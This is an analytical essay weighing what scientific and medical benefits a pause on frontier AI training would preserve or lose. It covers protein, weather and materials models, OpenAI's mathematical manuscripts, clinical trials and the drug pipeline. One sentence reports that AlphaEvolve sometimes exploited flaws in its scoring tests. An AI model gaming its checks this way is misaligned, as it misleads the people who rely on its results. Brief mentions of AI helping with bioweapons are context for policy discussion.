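The methods that make an existing model more useful can also make it more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to the web and laboratory equipment, and could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. They suggest a "safety buffer", or introducing safeguards before a model becomes dangerously capable, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. Such improvements are hard to control because they are cheap enough for many people to make.

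High costs per task deter some criminals less than they deter ordinary users. An insurer needs thousands of good answers every day, but Ord points out that someone who has stolen a model and wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few. Extra inference could therefore make an existing model much more dangerous when a few people use it, while adding little to its everyday value.

Some pause proposals could therefore restrict scaffolds as well as training. AI Futures Project describes its simplest option as a temporary pause on improving the capabilities of frontier models. Read literally, that would include scaffolds, but requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference would not stop people from building them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", and an old model in a powerful new scaffold might not qualify. If regulators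 had to approve each combination of model and scaffold, users would keep today's products but might wait a long time for better ones, even ones that use the same model.

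## Scientific discoveries by narrow and by general systems

Both sides of the pause debate cite famous discoveries. Supporters of a pause can cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that narrow AI is enough. Opponents can cite the hundreds of proofs OpenAI published in October 2026, which came from a general model the company had not yet released. Counting a discovery for either side requires knowing how much of the work the AI did.

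An AI system's contribution to a discovery is easier to assess if we know what the system did, what people did, whether independent experts have checked the result, and whether an existing model could repeat or extend it. In October 2025, for example, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only located published papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Because people had written the proofs, the episode was no evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new. Mathematicians still find such searches useful, and existing models could go on doing them throughout a pause.

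### Proteins, weather and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, described by Jumper and colleagues in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It begins by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If two distant positions on the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil their fit unless the other changed too. A neural network refines its estimate of how each pair of positions relates, turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates, and feeds its prediction back in to improve it. It also gives each position a confidence score.

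In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbone of a typical protein to within about one ångström, less than the width of an atom. The next best method was off by nearly three. Google DeepMind has since put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind cites, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures, although the most productive laboratories may have been the most eager to use it. Experiments are still necessary. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with crystallography data and found errors even in some parts that AlphaFold had marked as highly reliable.

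Researchers have also continued to make discoveries with AlphaFold 2 long after its training ended. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, found previously unknown Cas13 enzymes by combining AlphaFold 2's predicted structures with older software. Biologists usually look for new enzymes by comparing sequences, which works badly for distantly related enzymes that have kept a similar shape. People chose what to look for and checked what they found, and a frozen narrow system made the search possible.

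Weather forecasting is an even simpler example of narrow AI. A physical model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and water. A learned model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, described by Lam and colleagues in 2023, uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict six hours ahead, then repeats this until the forecast reaches ten days. It beat the best physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and produced a forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

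ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20 per cent better than its physical model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. ECMWF still runs the physical model alongside it, partly because the physical model had a finer grid. AIFS also starts each forecast from the physical system's estimate of current conditions. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the physical model did better than several leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, where the learned models tended to predict values closer to those in their training data. A more capable chatbot would help little with any of this, so a freeze on general models would do forecasters very little harm.

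Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome addresses a less settled problem. It takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given type of cell. Researchers estimate a mutation's effect by comparing AlphaGenome's predictions for the DNA with and without the mutation. In the 2025 preprint, it matched or beat the best other models on 24 of 26 tests of this kind. However, it is less accurate when the DNA that controls a gene lies more than 100,000 letters away, and when predicting differences between types of cell. It also predicts only what happens inside cells, so it cannot determine whether a mutation will lead to disease in a patient. Predicting that will probably require many more measurements of cells and patients.

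### GNoME and its critics

Narrow systems have had disappointments too. In November 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a network trained to predict the energy of crystals, had found 2.2 million new structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. A crystal is stable here if no combination of other known materials made of the same elements has lower energy. The researchers checked the predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations and reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

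The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley had reported making 41 of 58 target materials, which it had chosen partly with GNoME's data. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the results and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The calculations had assumed that each kind of atom had its own place in the crystal, but in many samples different kinds of atoms probably shared the same places, which would make those samples known compounds.

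Google DeepMind's GNoME produced a very long list of candidate crystals, and calling them discoveries made narrow AI look more productive than it was. Researchers still had to decide which candidates were worth making, make them, and identify the products correctly. Some of that work needs laboratories and some needs judgement that a better general model might supply, so supporters of a pause cannot simply count GNoME's crystals among the benefits they would keep.

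### AlphaEvolve and the AI co-scientist

General models have also made discoveries, often inside scaffolds. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) starts with a program and an automatic test that scores it, both written by people. Gemini models propose changes to the program, the scaffold runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into the next prompt. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

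Anyone can check the matrix result by working through the algebra, and AlphaEvolve produced it with Gemini 2.0 models, which are now old. A pause would preserve this kind of discovery, and newer existing models could probably extend it. The underlying model still matters, since AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers restricted it to a small one. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems for which someone can write a good test. When mathematicians including Terence Tao tried it on 67 problems, it sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, which people then had to fix.

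Google's AI co-scientist (Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) works on questions whose answers cannot be tested automatically. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks them so that the best can be refined. In the best-known trial, the microbiologist José Penadés asked how certain fragments of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Within two days the system proposed that the fragments attach themselves to the tails of different viruses, which his group had concluded from years of experiments but not yet published. However, the system's input included a 2023 paper from his group that already described the fragments taking tails from viruses. Although the system still had to connect findings in the literature, this was a smaller step than the headlines implied. Humans ran the experiments that confirmed the answer.

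### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. They cover 372 groups of related results, and an unreleased model produced most of them. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so it is less clear what people contributed. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also came up with some of the questions, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised ones.

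OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification.

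About 42 per cent of the main results had a computer-checked proof in Lean at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, over 200 of these results had no such proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among those that Lean has not checked.

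Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the code states the same theorem as the paper. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids, came with such a proof in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the code did not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

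The theorem may also be weaker than announced. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. After physicists advising on the release published the Lean code, the mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes.

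Readability is a separate difficulty. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician's senior colleague found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it outright as a journal editor. But a proof can be useful before anyone understands it. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical complications from his work, though he doubted that anybody yet understood the proof.

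Even if most of the results hold up, their relevance to a pause depends on when it begins. A pause that began before OpenAI trained the model would have prevented or delayed many of them, but if one began now, people could keep using the model to prove theorems as long as the rules allowed it. Each result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so cost would not be a serious obstacle.

It is also unclear how many of the 372 groups needed the new model. Claude Fable apparently reproduced about half of Astra's ten results from August, so older models may be able to prove some of these too. Giving Astra and Fable the published problems without the proofs would test this. The same mathematician asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That was one question to one model, and Sol might have been right, but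 it suggests that older models may not be much help in checking or extending the newest models' work.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. His reason is open science, but the list would be just as useful for judging a pause. If the next model solved a third of those problems at similar cost, the new solutions would be a good measure of what mathematics had lost by waiting for it. If it solved almost none, the present model would already have captured most of what was within reach.

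72news.ru also reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Claude, and that researchers have since verified it. If the report is right, its relevance to the argument about a pause depends on which Claude model he used. If the public could already use that model in the summer, the proof would be an extreme example of an existing model having abilities that people had not yet used.

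### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". They had asked Claude to find interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe a survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed these to the 20 most promising. One agent found that an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria sat next to a long series of repeated DNA sequences. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as a similar pattern of repeats.

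The company's scientists then tested the finding in the laboratory and found that the repeats produce distinct short pieces of RNA. Nobody knows what the system does, and its resemblance to CRISPR does not mean that it can edit genes. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in one of these viruses, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with a neighbouring gene, and propose that the three parts form one family of systems. The work has not yet gone through peer review.

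Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had found essentially the same thing. He says both findings involve the same genes in the same viruses. He had used Claude extensively, and Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude had access to his project files and messages. According to the photograph caption in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team shared its research with Claude.

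Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says he cannot prove it did, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model through its training, but finds it more plausible that people gave the search more direction than the words "autonomous discovery" suggest. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, notes that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists and the lead author used to work in Doudna's laboratory. They knew which family of enzymes was worth searching.

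If Claude found the pattern without help from Mestre's work, an existing model can already search for new biology in databases that nobody has time to read, and could keep doing so for years during a pause. If it had learned of the system from his files, the case shows much less about what the model could discover by itself, though the model would still save experts weeks of tedious searching. Anthropic could test whether the model can make such discoveries by itself by having the same agents search for other enzyme families, with outside biologists choosing the families and checking the results against unpublished work.

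### General models that use narrow tools

The line between narrow and general AI is becoming harder to draw, because a general model can plan a project and call narrow systems to do parts of it. In "AI scientist" demonstrations, the general model often gets the credit, although the narrow tools may do the hardest calculations. For example, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude designed small proteins intended to attach to 15 target proteins, as many medicines do. It chose where on each target to attach them, ran publicly available specialist models to generate and rank designs, and decided which to improve.

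People chose the targets, wrote a long set of instructions and approved requests for access, but gave no scientific guidance after the work began. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. The report comes from the company that sells Claude, but the laboratory tests make it stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

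The experiment also compared two general models with the same narrow tools, which makes it possible to estimate what the better general model added. If a design works with probability h, independently of the others, then the number of designs that a laboratory must test for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − h)

rounded up.

| Campaign | Designs that attached | Designs to test |
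|---|---|---|
| Typical campaign today | 10–15% | 19–29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets together | 22.6% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets together | 26.7% | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% | 7 |

Opus 4.8, the less capable model, accounts for most of the tests saved compared with a typical campaign, and Mythos Preview saves only two more. Having Mythos Preview work on one target at a time helped more than switching to it from Opus, but in that setup it could also use up to three times as much computing for the specialist models. These numbers are rough because success rates ranged from zero to 90 per cent across targets. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, but Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

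Systems that combine a general model with narrow tools partly support the case for a pause. If developers may still train narrow tools, a general model that never changes can become more useful as its tools improve. But these systems also undermine the claim that narrow AI would be enough by itself. Specialists used to spend days or weeks running these protein models, and a small laboratory that has no specialists might get little from them without Claude. A rule that kept the narrow tools but restricted the general model would lose much of the benefit. Anthropic currently blocks protein design for ordinary users of Claude Fable 5, because the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon.

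### When a discovery counts against a pause

A discovery by an existing general model supports the claim that a pause would preserve most of AI's benefits, since that model would remain available. A pause would delay the work that the next model would do and existing ones can't. Opponents of a pause sometimes treat each new discovery as an argument for training larger models, but it directly shows only that past training was useful.

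Failure by existing systems is not enough to show that such work exists. Suppose no model can design a practical room-temperature superconductor, and successive models have come no closer. A ten-year pause might then delay it very little, because the models that developers would have trained in those years might have failed as well. The evidence against the claim is strongest for a class of problems that every existing system fails and that successive models have been approaching. For one such problem, the expected loss over a given period is

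loss = V · (P₁ − P₀)

where V is the value of solving it by the end of the period, P₁ is the chance of a solution by then if development continues, and P₀ is the chance with existing systems. P₀ includes what people would discover with those systems' help, and what they would discover on their own.

Mathematics provides the clearest example so far. Astra settled five of Bloom's 68 conjectures, and 17 had solutions by the end of October, many of them from OpenAI's unreleased model. If the 17 include Astra's five, a freeze at Astra might have delayed up to 12 solutions, though some of those may have come from people, older models or more spending. The freeze would still have delayed real discoveries, and a similar group of problems is presumably now just beyond the unreleased model's reach.

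Researchers can easily overestimate how many problems need a better model. An existing model may not have solved a problem because it had too few attempts or the wrong tools, or because nobody asked it to try. A researcher who tested only Mythos Preview on TNFα would have wrongly concluded that the problem needed a better model. Researchers can also overlook problems that a better model would solve, because a score that counts only complete solutions can stay at zero while models get steadily closer. None of Claude's 90 designs for one bacterial protein attached reliably, but one showed a weak signal in repeated tests, which isn't enough to tell whether the next model would succeed.

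### Thought and experiments

In mathematics, a better model can lead directly to new results because a proof needs no laboratory. OpenAI could produce hundreds of proofs in a few weeks. A pause would therefore delay more discoveries per month in mathematics than in almost any other field. But few people would be harmed soon by the delay, because most proofs have no immediate use.

Biology depends much more on data and experiments. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over five decades, often at great expense. Learned weather models also rely on decades of observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations. More capable general models could not have replaced those measurements. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN (in a report carried by Scripps News) that biology will need robots for the delicate one-off tasks a good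 student does almost by instinct, and that such robots are not close to ready.

Claude designed the proteins in two days, while the laboratory tests took weeks, so a model that designed them twice as fast would save one day. Chemical analysis is similar. Claude Opus 5 processed the raw data from two instruments in less than 25 minutes and matched the laboratory's results. The laboratory delivered its report four days after the first measurement, but its chemists spent only about two minutes of hands-on work on each of the simpler spectra, and the sample was in a queue for much of the four days. An existing model can already remove some of that wait, and a better one could not remove much more.

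Better thinking can still help where experiments are slow. AlphaFold replaced many months of laboratory work once enough data existed, and a model that chose better experiments could reduce the number a laboratory has to run, perhaps from 500 to 50. In the protein campaign, the better model only reduced the number of tests from 12 to 10, but designing a small protein is among the easier parts of biology to automate. The gain could be much larger for questions where experts don't know what to test, such as why a disease begins, but no experiment has yet compared older and newer models on such questions.

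## Medical trials, devices and the drug pipeline

Doctors can use a discovery in biology to help patients only after trials have shown that it is safe and works. Some existing AI systems have already been through such trials. For new medicines, the trials usually take longer than the discovery itself, which affects how much benefit a pause would lose and when anyone would notice the loss.

### A narrow system that reads mammograms

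The Swedish MASAI trial is among the strongest evidence that narrow AI can improve care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

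*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three published analyses. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a difference of about 75 cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

Finding more cancers is a doubtful benefit if the extra ones are harmless and screening still misses the dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as it was designed to do, but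 did not establish a decrease. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups.

Nobody has yet measured whether fewer women die. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. But some small invasive tumours would never have caused trouble, and only years of follow-up can show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

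A freeze on frontier models would not affect Transpara, and newer versions of it may not add much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian mammograms. The later version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45 per cent. Several rival systems reach almost the same overall accuracy on Norwegian data, and the researchers suspect that the systems are close to the limit of what is achievable. Some interval cancers probably cannot be seen in the earlier image.

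Narrow AI has also helped doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40 to 55 per cent. But relying on AI may make doctors worse at finding these growths without it. In another study, doctors working without AI found them in 28 per cent of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22 per cent afterwards.

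### A general model in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on a general model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to officers with and without the tool, which Penda had given to a random half of the staff at each clinic. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. Officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors.

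Penda got this result only after redesigning the tool and working with staff on how they used it. In the first version, from 2024, officers had to press a button to ask for advice. They did so in only about 60 per cent of visits, and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal forced the officer to acknowledge a warning before going on. Engineers then had to cut the response time to below three seconds, because slow advice arrived after the officer had told the patient what to do. Even so, in the first month officers who could see the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as colleagues who could not. That changed after Penda appointed someone at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual officers and showed them how they ranked against their peers.

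Korom and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in medical AI is now putting models to use, rather than the models themselves. Several of them work for OpenAI, which paid for the study, and they did not compare GPT-4o with anything newer. Still, the same model was much more useful after the redesign and coaching, both of which could continue during a pause.

Fewer recorded errors may not mean healthier patients. In a trial published in June 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues again randomised Penda's officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. The two groups were spread very differently across the 16 clinics, and after adjusting for this, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. But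 the confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the true effect could be zero.

The trial did confirm that the tool improved decisions. Reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool. The model cost four cents per patient, and officers with the tool spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. Most people who visit such a clinic get better whoever treats them, so the main outcome had little room to improve. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

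The evidence is mixed on whether a newer model would have helped these patients more. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and found 92 per cent wholly or mostly appropriate, yet officers fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. A better model would not have changed much for officers who ignored good advice. But the sample includes only warnings GPT-4o gave, not mistakes it missed, and a newer model might notice more of those. OpenAI reports that performance on its own health benchmark doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a later model that reasons before it answers. Penda, however, had preferred faster answers to that kind of reasoning.

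Sánchez describes a similar waste in a trial that used written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Written cases leave out the hardest part of the job, getting the relevant facts from a patient, so GPT-4's own score probably overstates how well it would do in practice.

By the time the Kenyan trial was published, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with several newer models. Agweyu and colleagues say their results should serve as a benchmark for one point in time. During a pause, a hospital could run a two-year trial and then keep using the model it had tested.

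### Many authorised devices, little evidence about patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised for sale. On 5 September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs, and the agency warns that it is incomplete. About 96 per cent of the devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. None of them uses a large language model or other generative AI, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The listed devices are all narrow AI, and a freeze on frontier training would not remove any of them.

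The list doesn't show how much these devices improve patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device authorised by early December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. The search relied largely on trial numbers on the FDA's own pages, so it could have missed trials that hospitals ran after a device went on sale. The true number may be higher, but it is unlikely to be a large share of the 1,357 devices.

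Some devices and programs have performed poorly when tested. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis alarm, used in more than half of American hospitals, that missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while issuing alerts for 18 per cent of all admitted patients. A pause would give hospitals time to find out which tools work, but little reason to do so, since insurers often pay for an authorised device whether or not it helps, and a trial can only cost the maker money or embarrass it.

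General models have not yet entered this system. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency may assess these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first testing their knowledge and safe behaviour, then gathering evidence from real or realistic practice. One difficulty for the agency is that a device can change whenever its underlying model does. A freeze would ease that problem and might bring existing general models into regulated care sooner than continued progress would.

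### From target to approval

New medicines take much longer to develop than new software. Researchers begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity they think a drug should change. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it and test it for safety in animals. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small number of people, phase 2 trials give the first real indication of whether the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a large group.

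The table's figures for the early stages come from industry benchmarks that Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The figures from phase 1 onwards come from the trade association BIO's analysis of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Typical years | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Turning it into a promising lead | 1.5 | 75% |
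| Improving the lead | 2.0 | 85% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% |

The stages add up to 16 years, slightly more than the usual estimate of 10 to 15. About one project in 36 ends in an approved drug, and 8 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials are eventually approved. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, partly because many drugs act on their target as intended without helping patients. Even a perfectly designed molecule fails in phase 2 if the target is wrong. AI that only designs molecules faster can shorten the first 5.5 years but not the other 10.5.

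### What AI has added so far

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best-known drug for which AI helped choose the target and design the molecule. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico's software ranked possible targets and suggested TNIK, a protein that biologists had mostly studied in cancer. Generative models then produced candidate molecules to block it. Insilico says it went from target to a molecule ready for safety tests in about 18 months, compared with 4.5 years in the table. This is the company's own account of one successful project, so it is not a fair estimate of the average time saved.

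The phase 2a trial of rentosertib, which Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lasted 12 weeks and had 71 patients in China. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 who took a placebo. Combining the published confidence intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 millilitres for the difference between the two groups, so chance could explain it. The trial was mainly a test of safety, and some patients had to stop treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Rentosertib is promising, but most drugs that look promising at this stage fail later.

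AI has also found antibiotics. In 2020 Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to search a library of existing compounds. The search identified halicin, once studied as a diabetes drug, which killed many resistant bacteria and cured infections in mice. In 2025 a team from the same laboratory used generative models to design more than 36 million compounds. The team made 24 of them, and seven worked against bacteria. In mice, one reduced gonorrhoea infections and another reduced skin infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA. None of these compounds had reached human trials when the teams published.

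With antibiotics, the bigger obstacle may be money. Doctors rightly hold new ones in reserve, so the drugs sell poorly. The company Achaogen won American approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year, which more capable AI would not have prevented.

Existing tools can find new uses for approved drugs, which can then skip most of the pipeline. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI searched a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, and suggested that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with Covid-19. The FDA authorised its emergency use nine months later. In a British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients, 12 per cent of those offered the drug died within 28 days, against 14 per cent of the rest. BenevolentAI's software was far less capable than any current frontier model.

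Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Boston Consulting Group, counted the drug candidates found with AI that had finished a trial by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, and in phase 2, 4 of 10 did. If those rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, 18 per cent of drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 8 per cent.

But 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74 per cent, and the historical rate of 29 per cent is well inside that range. The phase 1 result is firmer, though it mostly shows that people tolerate the drugs. The sample may also make AI look more successful than it is, because companies decide which of their drugs to advertise as AI-discovered and can quietly drop failures. Some of the drugs were also more likely to succeed from the start, because they act on targets that other medicines had already shown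 to work or are old drugs with a new use. Almost all of these candidates came from narrow systems, so even a reliable success rate would not show what a better general model could add.

### Approvals during a five-year pause

Suppose regulators approve 50 new medicines a year, each 12 years after its project began. Suppose also that a five-year pause stops developers from training models that would have led to ten more successful medicines from each year's new projects, and that AI catches up as soon as the pause ends.

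| Years since the pause began | Medicines approved with the pause | Medicines approved without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 250 | 250 |
| 6–12 | 350 | 350 |
| 13–17 | 250 | 300 |

A review of drug approvals on the last day of the five-year pause would find no loss, because every medicine that reached patients during the pause would have come from a project that began before it. The 50 missing medicines would have reached patients 13 to 17 years after the pause began, when few people would connect their absence with it. New drugs would arrive just as steadily during the pause even if it stopped drug discovery altogether, so supporters of a pause would be wrong to cite that steady flow as evidence that little had been lost.

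The table is based on the assumption that better models would help only with discovery. If they also shortened trials already under way by a year, about 50 more medicines would arrive before the end of the pause, and the loss from pausing would be visible much sooner. Existing models can do part of that work. In 2024 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health reported that a system built on GPT-4 cut the time needed to screen patients for trials by 43 per cent.

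### Amodei's case for more capable systems

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could do in 5 to 10 years what biologists would otherwise do in 50 to 100. He imagines millions of copies of a system more intelligent than most Nobel laureates. As well as analysing data, they would choose the problems, design the experiments, direct people or robots in the laboratory, and invent new methods.

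Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries that let researchers measure or change living things in new ways, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR. He thinks more advanced AI could make these discoveries come at least ten times as fast, because they depend more on insight than on waiting for equipment. Biologists first noticed CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If he is right, a pause would delay the tools and ideas that later medicines depend on, and counting only the drugs that today's systems can find would miss most of the loss.

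Choosing better targets would affect the pipeline most directly. Companies now put about 13 drugs into trials for every one approved. If better targets doubled the success rate in phase 2, companies would need only six or seven, and the same patients and money would yield twice as many medicines. Better measurements could also shorten trials by letting researchers learn sooner whether a drug is working.

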